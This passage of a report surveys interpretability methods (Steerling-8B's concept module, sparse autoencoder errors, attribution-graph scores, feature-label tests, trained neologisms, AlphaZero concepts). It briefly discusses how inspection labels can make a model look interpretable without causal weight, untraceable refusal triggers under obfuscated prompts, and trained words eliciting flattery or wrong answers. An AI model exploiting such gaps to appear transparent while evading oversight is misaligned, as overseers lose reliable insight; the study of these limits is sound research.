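| First stage, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| First stage, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| First stage, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before mid-training, steering expressed the concepts slightly more strongly than a prompt did, but the writing was much worse. About a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, never became active in the concept module however strongly Guide Labs added them. The company attributes this to the absence of such additions during training.

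Mid-training therefore included four short phases of practice. Guide Labs added a concept at tokens that expressed it, then trained the module to detect the concept and the model to produce words typical of it. In a shorter trial of mid-training, the concept rating was 1.244 with these phases and 1.208 without them, while quality was 1.139 with them and 0.989 without. So most of the improvement in expressing concepts came from ordinary further training, and the practice mainly improved the writing.

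In the trial run, the model activated the target concept after a single addition, which suggests the earlier failures became less common. The paper gives no new count of the concepts that fail, and steering the final model still scores slightly lower than a simple prompt did before mid-training.

Successful steering shows that people can use a concept to change a model's text, but not how much the model relies on that concept when nobody intervenes, especially if the model was trained to respond to steering.

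### Can the model do without its residual?

Guide Labs reports in its announcement that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The company takes this as a sign that most of the useful information passes through the concepts.

An earlier design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual and passed only named and discovered concepts to the output. But when Guide Labs compared smaller models with and without a residual, the model without one predicted text clearly worse from the start and never caught up. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, it levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the model with a residual. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual lost nearly half of the margin above chance. Guide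 Labs decided to keep the residual.

The two findings are compatible because the experiments differ. In the first, Guide Labs deleted the residual from a finished model that had been trained to work without some of it. In the second, the model was trained without a residual from the start. Multiple-choice benchmarks can also miss damage to ordinary writing, because the model only has to rank a few answers. Measuring how well the finished model predicts ordinary text without its residual would be a more sensitive test.

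The model without a residual automatically had a concept contribution of 1, although it performed worse and its concepts were no easier to understand. Guide Labs warns that this perfect score is not a sign of a better explanation.

Both experiments keep the discovered concepts, so neither tests the named concepts alone. Removing the discovered concepts as well as the residual would show how well the model can write using only the named ones. That result would be the closest equivalent to a completeness score for Steerling-8B.

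Adding the whole module, residual included, seems to reduce performance only slightly. Guide Labs compared models with and without it and describes the drop as small and constant across scales. Across seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six older open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models were trained on different data with 2 to 16 times as much compute, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the module.

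### Readable labels without causal weight

In a post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, a critic objects to training a model on the same concept labels that people later use to inspect it. The critic calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique" and warns that the model could look interpretable even if the listed concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

Guide Labs does not appear to have replied to the post, but its paper addresses the general concern. It separates causal faithfulness, meaning that an explanation correctly predicts the effect of changing a concept's value, from semantic faithfulness, meaning that the concept's name correctly describes what the value represents. Leakage is a failure of semantic faithfulness, because the explanation can still predict the effect of a change perfectly even though the name is incomplete. Guide Labs also warns that if the residual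 dominates, the split would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". As remedies, it proposes training on concept labels, penalizing the residual and reporting how much the residual contributes.

This answers part of the objection. Suppose a concept has a value of 0.8 and contributes 1.6 points to a token's score. Lowering its value to 0.3, with everything else fixed, reduces the score by exactly 1 point. Editing a concept in the module therefore does have a causal effect.

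But the same calculation would hold for a concept with a random embedding and a false name. The calculation also requires holding the residual fixed. In normal use, the residual adjusts to the concept values, so a wrong value has no effect on the output. The critic's worry is therefore still reasonable for a model that nobody is editing. The best evidence against it would be a large named share and named concepts that can predict text on their own.

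Even then, the explanation would cover only the last step. If "criminal law" raises the score of "guilty", the module shows by how much, but not how the 32 layers below it linked the passage to criminal law. Guide Labs acknowledges that its approach does not make the whole model transparent.

### Other language models with concept layers

Most other language models with concept layers do narrower tasks. Sun and colleagues (2025) built concept bottlenecks into large language models for classification and controlling generated text. According to Guide Labs, the team used ChatGPT to define concepts for particular datasets, such as sport, business and technology for a collection of news articles. A list this short is much easier to check for completeness, but it is of little use for other kinds of text.

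*Concept Layers* (2025) describes a way to add concepts to an existing language model instead of training a new one. It projects the activations at one or more layers onto a space in which each dimension measures how closely the text relates to a concept. The paper reports that the altered model performs about as well as the original and largely agrees with it. This agreement is a form of fidelity that doesn't apply to Steerling-8B, because Guide Labs trained that model with its concepts from the start and it has no original to agree with.

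*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) presents a text classification method that places concept layers at several depths and passes summaries of them to the part of the model that makes the prediction. An auditor could use these layers to inspect earlier steps that Steerling-8B's single module does not cover. But the model learns its own concept dimensions instead of starting from a list of names, so someone still has to work out what each one means.

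## How much do automatically discovered features leave out?

Most language models have no built-in concept module like the one in Steerling-8B. To explain one of these models, researchers usually train a second network to find features in its activations, then ask a language model to name the features. Both steps can lose information, because the features may not fully rebuild the activations and a name may not fully describe its feature.

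### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads a layer's activations, *x*, and calculates a value for every feature in its dictionary. *DECODE* (2026) gives the typical size of a dictionary as 16,384 to 262,144 features. The encoder then sets most of these values to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by its feature's direction and adds up the results:

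feature values = σ(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

rebuilt activations = *W*_d × feature values + *b*

The autoencoder learns the weights *W*ₑ and *W*_d and the constants *b* and *c* through training that makes the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals. The step σ sets most values to zero. In the TopK design, it keeps only the *k* largest.

Suppose a language model is about to describe a drug as "safe" or "unsafe". Its activations combine three features at right angles: "medicine" with a value of 5, "trial results" with 2 and "negation" with 0.5. An autoencoder that keeps only the two largest features drops "negation". The squared length of the activations is 25 + 4 + 0.25 = 29.25, and the squared length of the error is 0.25, so the error is less than 1% of the total.

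But suppose that the score of "unsafe" exceeds the score of "safe" by 8 times the negation value. The difference is then 4 with the original activations and zero with the rebuilt ones, so the probability the model gives "unsafe" falls from 98% to 50%.

### Two measures of what is lost

The first common measure is unexplained variance, which is the average squared length of the error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. It would be low in the drug example.

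The second measure is the rise in prediction loss. Researchers run the language model on ordinary text, replace one layer's activations with the rebuilt ones, and run the later layers on those. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. In the drug example, if "unsafe" is correct, the loss on that word rises from 0.02 to 0.69.

Researchers often convert the rise into a percentage. *SharedSAE* (2026) gives the formula:

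loss recovered = (loss with mean activations − loss with rebuilt activations) ÷ (loss with mean activations − normal loss)

The percentage of loss an autoencoder recovers depends on how badly the model performs when its activations are replaced with their mean, so the rise in loss from using the autoencoder is easier to interpret. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with activations rebuilt by the autoencoder is 2.25, and the loss with mean activations is 7.0. The autoencoder then recovers 4.75 of the 5.0 increase, or 95%, even though the rise of 0.25 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 22%. If the loss with mean activations were only 4.0, the same autoencoder would recover 87.5%.

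The two measures can rank autoencoders differently. *ReSAE* (2026) describes modified autoencoders for four layers of Pythia-1.4B, a small language model. They explained less variance than ordinary ones at every level of sparsity, but the model predicted text better with their reconstructions when each layer's reconstruction started from the original activations. The lowest loss with their reconstructions was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unaltered model.

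### When 99.96% explained leaves a third unexplained

Unexplained variance can look very small because one direction dominates the activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to massive activations, unusually large values that occur at a few positions in the text and often depend little on its content. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

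If *w* is that direction's share of the variance, then

total unexplained = *w* × (unexplained share along the direction) + (1 − *w*) × (unexplained share elsewhere)

An autoencoder rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly, so that direction adds almost nothing to the total error. In Qwen-2.5-7B, all other directions together held only about 0.11% of the variance. The autoencoder missed 33% of that, which is 0.04% of the total variance, so its score on the standard measure was 99.96% explained.

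The other directions matter for the model's behavior. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and added it back to the result. With the same number of active features, this reduced the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44%.

The dominant direction also affects which features look important. Many different combinations of features can rebuild it, and each training run finds a different one. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features by how much the loss rose when each was removed. Of the top 50, 47 had no match in an autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A name for one of those 47 may describe a chance result of training the autoencoder more than anything in GPT-2. When they removed the dominant direction before training the autoencoders, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features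 in the affected models had a match.

### The "dark matter" of sparse autoencoders

By 2024, scaling results suggested that enlarging the dictionary, an obvious remedy for missing features, might reduce the error only to a plateau above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the remaining error. They used published autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text.

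The first test was whether the error could be predicted from the original activations. On held-out activations, a linear regression explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. A second regression, which predicted the error vector itself, explained between 15% and 72% of its variance. Random noise could not have been predicted by either regression.

If an autoencoder made every activation 10% too small, its error would be predictable because it would always be one tenth of the original activation. The autoencoders for Gemma did shrink activations by about 10%, but this was only part of the explanation, since the predicted errors often pointed in quite different directions from the activations. Engels and colleagues infer that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions.

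They divided the unexplained variance into three parts:

| Part | How they identified it | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Predictable error that falls as the dictionary grows | Removes more of it |
| Remaining linear error | Predictable error that remains when the trend is extended | Little or none |
| Nonlinear error | Error that the linear regression cannot predict | Little or none in middle layers |

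Suppose an autoencoder leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and the regression predicts half of that error, leaving a nonlinear error of 10% of the original variance. If a larger dictionary lowers the unexplained share to 17% and the regression predicts only 41% of that, the nonlinear error is still about 10%. Engels and colleagues saw this pattern in the middle layers when the number of active features stayed about the same. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell a little as the dictionary grew.

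The split between absent features and remaining linear error is less certain because it relies on extrapolating a curve beyond the largest autoencoders available. But the token-by-token results also suggest that larger autoencoders would only help to a limited extent, since the tokens that large ones reconstructed poorly were mostly the same as for small ones.

Nonlinear error also affects the model's behavior. When Engels and colleagues added either kind of error back into the rebuilt activations, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the amount restored. A better method of choosing which features to activate cut the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

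Nonlinear error may still contain things a person could name. New autoencoders trained on the two kinds of error left 59% of the nonlinear error and 54% of the linear error unexplained. Automatic labels for the features they found were about five percentage points better for the linear error. Both differences are in the expected direction but modest.

### Specialised and larger dictionaries

Specialising a dictionary can help more than enlarging it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes autoencoders trained only on Gemma 2 9B's activations on clinical text. Their error was smaller than that of general-purpose autoencoders, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. This fits the 2024 account, in which general dictionaries omit features they could in principle learn. A clinical dictionary would presumably do worse on poetry or computer code.

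Some of the newest scaling results come from transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output from a few active features, so it can replace the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature found at one layer can also contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers.

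In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such transcoders on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Their best version had 32,768 features per layer, with 360 active per token across all layers, and left 27% of the variance unexplained on average. In a version with the same number of active features at every layer, the unexplained share was 5% to 12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Allowing more active features in the hardest layers lowered their unexplained share by less than two percentage points.

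Doubling the number of features in the dictionary reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number active on each token reduced it by about 9%. If the trend for dictionary size continued, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary about 76 times as large. Zhuo and colleagues tested only a fourfold range of sizes, so the unexplained variance could stop falling before then.

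### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Unexplained variance at one layer is a poor guide to how much of an answer someone could trace, because the theoretical limits on the resulting output error are often loose. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which track influence through many layers for a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built these graphs from cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

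The researchers first replaced all the MLPs with the transcoder. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of 11.5%. With this transcoder in place, the model chose the same next token as the original model only 50% of the time. The test used tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on easier tokens was probably higher. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

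To study a particular prompt, the team added back the part of every MLP output that the features missed. They also held the attention pattern (which determines which tokens exchange information) and the scaling of activations at their values on that prompt. The resulting model then gave exactly the same output as the original. As with the residual in Steerling-8B, the match was exact because the team had added back whatever the features missed.

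An attribution graph shows the result as arrows connecting nodes for the tokens in the prompt, the active features, the possible outputs and the errors. Each error node represents the part of one MLP's output at one token that the features did not reproduce. Arrows lead out of each error node to later features, but none lead in, so the graph cannot show what caused the error.

### Replacement and completeness scores

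Ameisen and colleagues used two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features instead of errors. For both, they first took the absolute value of every arrow's weight and rescaled the weights of the arrows into each node to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the rescaled weights along it.

- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt along paths without any error node.
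- The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from tokens or features instead of errors, averaged over the nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.

Completeness has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in the subject, because it does not measure how well named concepts predict an output.

Suppose a token activates feature A, A activates feature B, and B raises the score of the answer. At each of these three steps, 80% of the input comes from the previous node and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.80, because every node gets 80% of its input from the token or a feature. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because it measures the share of influence on the answer that can be traced back through all three steps to the token.

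Longer paths therefore tend to lower the replacement score. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, switching from a separate transcoder for each layer to a cross-layer transcoder raised the replacement score from 0.37 to 0.61, but completeness only from 0.78 to 0.80. For another prompt, the average path was 3.7 steps long with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

Later teams have reported scores for open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes software for training cross-layer transcoders and gives approximate results for two small models. Zhuo and colleagues averaged their scores over 100 prompts.

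| Model and transcoder | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, CLT-Forge | 20–30% | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, up to 360 features active, free to move between layers | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Qwen3-8B, up to 360 features active, same number at every layer | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-8B, older design, 452 features active on average | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

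The last two rows show that worse reconstruction can accompany a better replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), in which several laboratories repeated and extended the Anthropic work, reports another mismatch. Fine-tuning transcoders for GPT-2 to keep the model's outputs closer to the original reduced a measure of the difference between the outputs from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

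A perfect replacement score is easy to achieve without explaining anything. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph built from all the original neurons scores 1.0 because it leaves no error. Those neurons may be no easier to understand. With 10 to 100 units active, one published family of transcoders did better than graphs that kept only the most active neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. A replacement score therefore needs a comparison with plain neurons at the same sparsity.

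### What the graph scores do not cover

The average scores come from prompts that the model answered correctly, mostly from ordinary text, and results can be much worse on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malicious software, disguised with misspellings and erratic capitals. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues also report that error nodes often keep them from tracing the important steps.

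Fixing the attention pattern leaves a second gap, which neither score measures. A graph can have few errors and still omit the most important step. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph linked the answer "B" to features active on the text after "(B)", but it did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step took place largely in attention.

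People also rarely read a whole graph, which can have millions of arrows. The team usually removed the least influential nodes and counted them as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while the default version, with 55 nodes, scored 0.70.

Even for the influence that does pass through features, the graphs give only an estimate. Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model and compared the effects on later features with the effects predicted from the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, which supports using the graphs to form hypotheses, but the predictions became much less accurate many layers after a change.

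### How researchers test a feature's name

A graph with no error nodes would still need names for its features. After one language model has proposed a label from the passages in which a feature is most active, a second one receives the label and tries to predict the feature's activity in other passages. There are three common tests:

- In simulation, the model predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.
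- In detection, the model judges whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage.
- In fuzzing, the model sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the label.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats a label as a hypothesis that also needs testing on hard negatives, passages that do not activate the feature but resemble ones that do. Without them, a label can easily be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If the test passages contain "Tom" only after "Hello", the label "Tom" gets a perfect score.

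In more varied text, "Tom" might appear 400 times and follow "Hello" in only 100 of them. The label would cover every case where the feature is active, but three quarters of its predictions would be wrong.

Experts make the same kind of mistake. Ameisen and colleagues at first took one of Haiku's arithmetic features to mean "the sum ends in 5". It actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Those sums all end in 5, but so do others, such as 7 + 8. They found the mistake because they could check the feature on every addition problem of that type, which is impossible for a feature about refusals or deception.

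### High scores without reading the label

The tests can contain clues to the right answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The site shows most active examples as 17-token passages centred on the token where the feature is strongest, so the middle token is nearly always marked in active examples, while it is almost never marked in inactive ones.

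Chen wrote a rule that uses neither the label nor the text and answers "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on active and inactive examples, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. A rule that used only the number of marks, which is easier to reconstruct, scored 0.969.

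Too few examples were informative to establish whether the language models had used these clues, and those few showed no sign that they had. But if a rule can score 0.979 without using a label, a high score is poor evidence that the label is good.

Chen then ran simulation tests on passages cut from ordinary text at random points. Over 49 features, the average correlation was 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled among the features, so the labels do carry information. But a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in a feature's activity. Some of the shortfall may come from the model making the predictions, since another model reached only 0.194 on the same kind of test.

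### How many labels pass?

Researchers have not agreed on a test for feature labels, so there is no accepted pass rate. *DECODE* notes that features have no true labels to compare with and that different tests can give conflicting results for the same label. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the testing procedure account for most of the variation in scores.

The study of text detectors produced one of the stricter results. The researchers asked language models to turn some of their feature labels into search patterns, then compared the matches with the places where the features were active. About half of the labels were almost perfect, with an F1 score (which combines coverage and precision) of at least 99.5%. The others were too broad to varying degrees. The researchers call the check informal. Search patterns also suit labels such as "the word Tom" better than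 labels such as "irony", so the share of accurate labels may be lower for abstract features.

A label can also be accurate without identifying its feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 features that experts had labelled in two language models. The experts used 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. They labelled 101 features "plural nouns". These features came from different layers and parts of the models and may have different functions, but a reader who sees only the labels cannot tell them apart.

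Pass rates usually count every feature equally, although a few features supply much more of the activation than others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared hundreds of sparse autoencoders. In the median one, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some they supplied over 30%. The features that contributed most were also harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. A pass rate based on randomly chosen features will therefore tend to overstate how much of the activation comes from features with adequate labels.

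### From 100 units of influence to 50

The losses from missing features and failed labels add up. Suppose that an attribution graph divides 100 units of influence on an answer as follows:

| Route to the answer | Units | Can a reader trace it to the prompt? | Can a reader say what it means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only through features with working names | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Through features, at least one with a label that fails | 30 | Yes | Not fully |
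| From an error node | 20 | No | No |

The replacement score is 0.80 because 80 units come from the prompt through features. If features with failed labels count as errors, the score falls to 0.50. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports a similar measure that counts only influence through features its software has sorted into groups. For that measure to be comparable to the 0.50 here, each group's name would also have to pass a test on new text.

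Multiplying the replacement score by the share of labels that pass would give the wrong answer. If 90% of the features in this graph had working labels, the product would be 0.72. The true figure can be much lower because the features with failed labels may carry more influence than the rest, and because a path makes sense only if every label along it works. If paths pass through three features, and working labels cover 85% of the influence at each, only about 49 of the 80 units remain (0.85³, or 61%).

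The calculation can also help show where more work would be most useful. If a better transcoder halved the influence of error nodes and the labels worked as often as before, the named share would rise from 50 to about 56 units. Correcting the labels on half of the 30 poorly named units would instead raise it to 65, but the replacement score would stay at 0.80.

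## Can the unexplained part be given names?

Correcting a label works only if a better one exists, and there may be no right word for some features. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for these, as people coined "doomscrolling" for a habit that had no name. Experiments show that an invented word can change a model's behavior, though sometimes without anyone learning what the word represents in the model.

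### The argument for new words

The argument starts from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the move followed a general pattern that people had not thought of. They also expect seemingly shared concepts to differ in detail. Researchers once named part of a network the "sentiment neuron" because its activation roughly tracked whether a text was positive. A new word for it, such as "sentiment-M" (M for machine), would remind them that the match is only approximate.

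Studies of chess programs provide evidence for and against this premise. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may drop information that no longer helps to choose a move. By contrast, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be read from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself, without seeing any human games.

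On this argument, if people and machines have different concepts, then understanding a machine is a communication problem. People need ways to refer to the machine's concepts and convey their own. Words can do this if they have a useful level of detail. Nobody would use a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, while "thing" conveys almost nothing. For a network, a full list of weights is too detailed and a list of inputs and outputs is too coarse.

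The weakest step in the argument is from communication to the need for new words, because people can usually describe something new by combining old words. Hewitt and colleagues concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though perhaps at great length. They reply that if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, they could hardly communicate and couldn't form words such as "houseboat". This is a good reason to want short names, but it doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title, because a concept that takes a paragraph to describe can still be described with the existing vocabulary.

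Some new words only shorten existing descriptions. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes a way to train a new token from written definitions alone, without changing the rest of the model. Any information about the concept that the token gains from this training was already in the definitions.

### Words for length, variety and quality

Hewitt and colleagues tried their idea on Gemma 2B, a small language model. The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token it can read. They added one token and adjusted only its embedding, using pairs of responses to the same instruction, so that the preferred response became more likely than the other. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves as before whenever the new token is absent.

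For length, they took 700 instructions and asked for either 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words, with the new word in place of "ensure". On other instructions, Gemma never met the limits with "ensure" and met them much more often with the new word. However, its normal answers were too short, so the new word may partly mean "write more". Requests for 50 words would help settle this, but the experiment covered only the two longer ranges.

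The researchers tested a new word for variety by having Gemma guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it found the right number within 100 tries only about 20% of the time. The new word greatly improved its chances, although a word meaning "avoid the obvious answer" might have done the same.

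One word was meant to teach people Gemma's concept of quality. Gemma wrote seven responses to each of 50 instructions and rated them from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-rated responses. When they used the word to ask for "extremely good" responses, Gemma's average self-rating was 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. When they asked for an "extremely not good" response to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds. This fits its tendency to rate refusals low, but anyone could have found that tendency by reading the ratings.

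### Asking a model what its new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven behaviors in a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, and asked the model to explain them. To check an explanation, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word. They tried single synonyms as well as longer instructions, which another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote from Gemma's answers to 12 questions.

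The table shows how far each prompt moved Gemma from its normal behavior, at 0%, to that of the training examples, at 100%.

| Behavior | New word | Instruction | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% ("unparalleled") |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% ("single") |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% ("tiny") |
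| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

For most of these behaviors, a few sentences of ordinary English worked about as well as the new word. A more capable model may not need a trained word. With ten examples in the prompt instead, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 96% on five of the behaviors, while Gemma averaged 46%.

Some of the synonyms probably reflect where training started more than they reflect the behavior. The embedding of the new word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of the embedding of "single", and the model's synonyms for the new word included "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". To check this, researchers could train the same word from several starting points and keep only the synonyms that recur.

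An explanation can also pass the test while describing behavior unlike the training examples. The training examples for wrong answers contained factual mistakes and other serious flaws. The instruction that scored 127% asked for, among other things, a random word or a random string of characters. Gibberish counts as a wrong answer, but it differs greatly from a plausible falsehood. In a stricter test, judges would try to tell the responses to the new word from the responses to its explanation.

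In an earlier trial, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word trained to produce one-sentence answers. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models in ways people would not expect. The researchers knew what the new word did only because they had trained it. Someone given only the synonym would have misunderstood the new word, even though the synonym worked.

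People can also control a property of a model's responses without understanding it. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for responses to which Gemini gives a higher probability than to a reference response, a property with no everyday name. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the new word and 28% with five examples in the prompt. We still don't know what makes a response likely in this sense. Brevity seems to be part of it, since 63% of the responses were also short. But it can't be the full explanation, because only 4% were short when the prompt asked for likely responses with more numbers.

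New words should also work in combination, since that is one of the main reasons for having them. When the team trained each word in a single sentence pattern, the average score fell from 101% to 52% once a prompt contained two new words. Training with more patterns raised the score for pairs to 76%. Models handle new words worse when they haven't been trained on them. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a finding that replacing one word with a newly coined near-synonym nearly halved machine translation performance.

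### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught the concepts, without naming them, to four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

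To choose a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with weaker ones it had considered. They looked for a concept vector *v* with few non-zero entries whose concept value was higher along the preferred continuation at every step:

*v*·*z*⁺ > *v*·*z*⁻

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations at the same step of the preferred and the weaker continuation. For plans that avoid something, the inequality reverses.

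This produced many candidates, some of which matched familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether they could teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the later version in the relevant positions. They trained the earlier version on examples of a concept, then tested whether it found the right moves in new positions. It improved more than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

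A novelty test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations, first for its own games and then for human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. Passing this test suggests that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play, but some human may still have thought of it.

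Each grandmaster received puzzles for three or four of the surviving concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
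| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. But any set of whole-puzzle changes that fits these figures has a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts, so the average gain is less certain than the reported error suggests.

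The study also had no control group of players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned mainly to look for strange moves, though they think players this strong already do so. The results are encouraging evidence that people can learn from AlphaZero, but weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts.

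One puzzle shows why the concepts are hard to name. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough to justify giving up the queen a few moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moved its queen to prepare an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of its own king.

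Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as exploiting weaknesses for long-term goals, often by improving the position of the pieces. They admit that it is not obvious what the two puzzles have in common. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to two of four. He may have learned to use a concept that nobody could fully put into words, whereas with "lack" people had a word that worked but didn't understand why.

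### Labels for what Steerling-8B discovered

For each of the 101,196 concepts that Steerling-8B learned without labels, Guide Labs calculated which tokens the concept's embedding makes most likely. If these tokens share a theme, such as database commands or British spellings, the concept can be labeled. In its post, the company shows 50 examples and presents them as part of a discovery of thousands of new concepts.

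The labels describe what a concept does to the output, but not when it is active. A concept that promotes "colour" and "organise" could be active throughout texts by British writers or only right before such words. Labels therefore also need to be tested on new passages, as researchers do for sparse autoencoder features.

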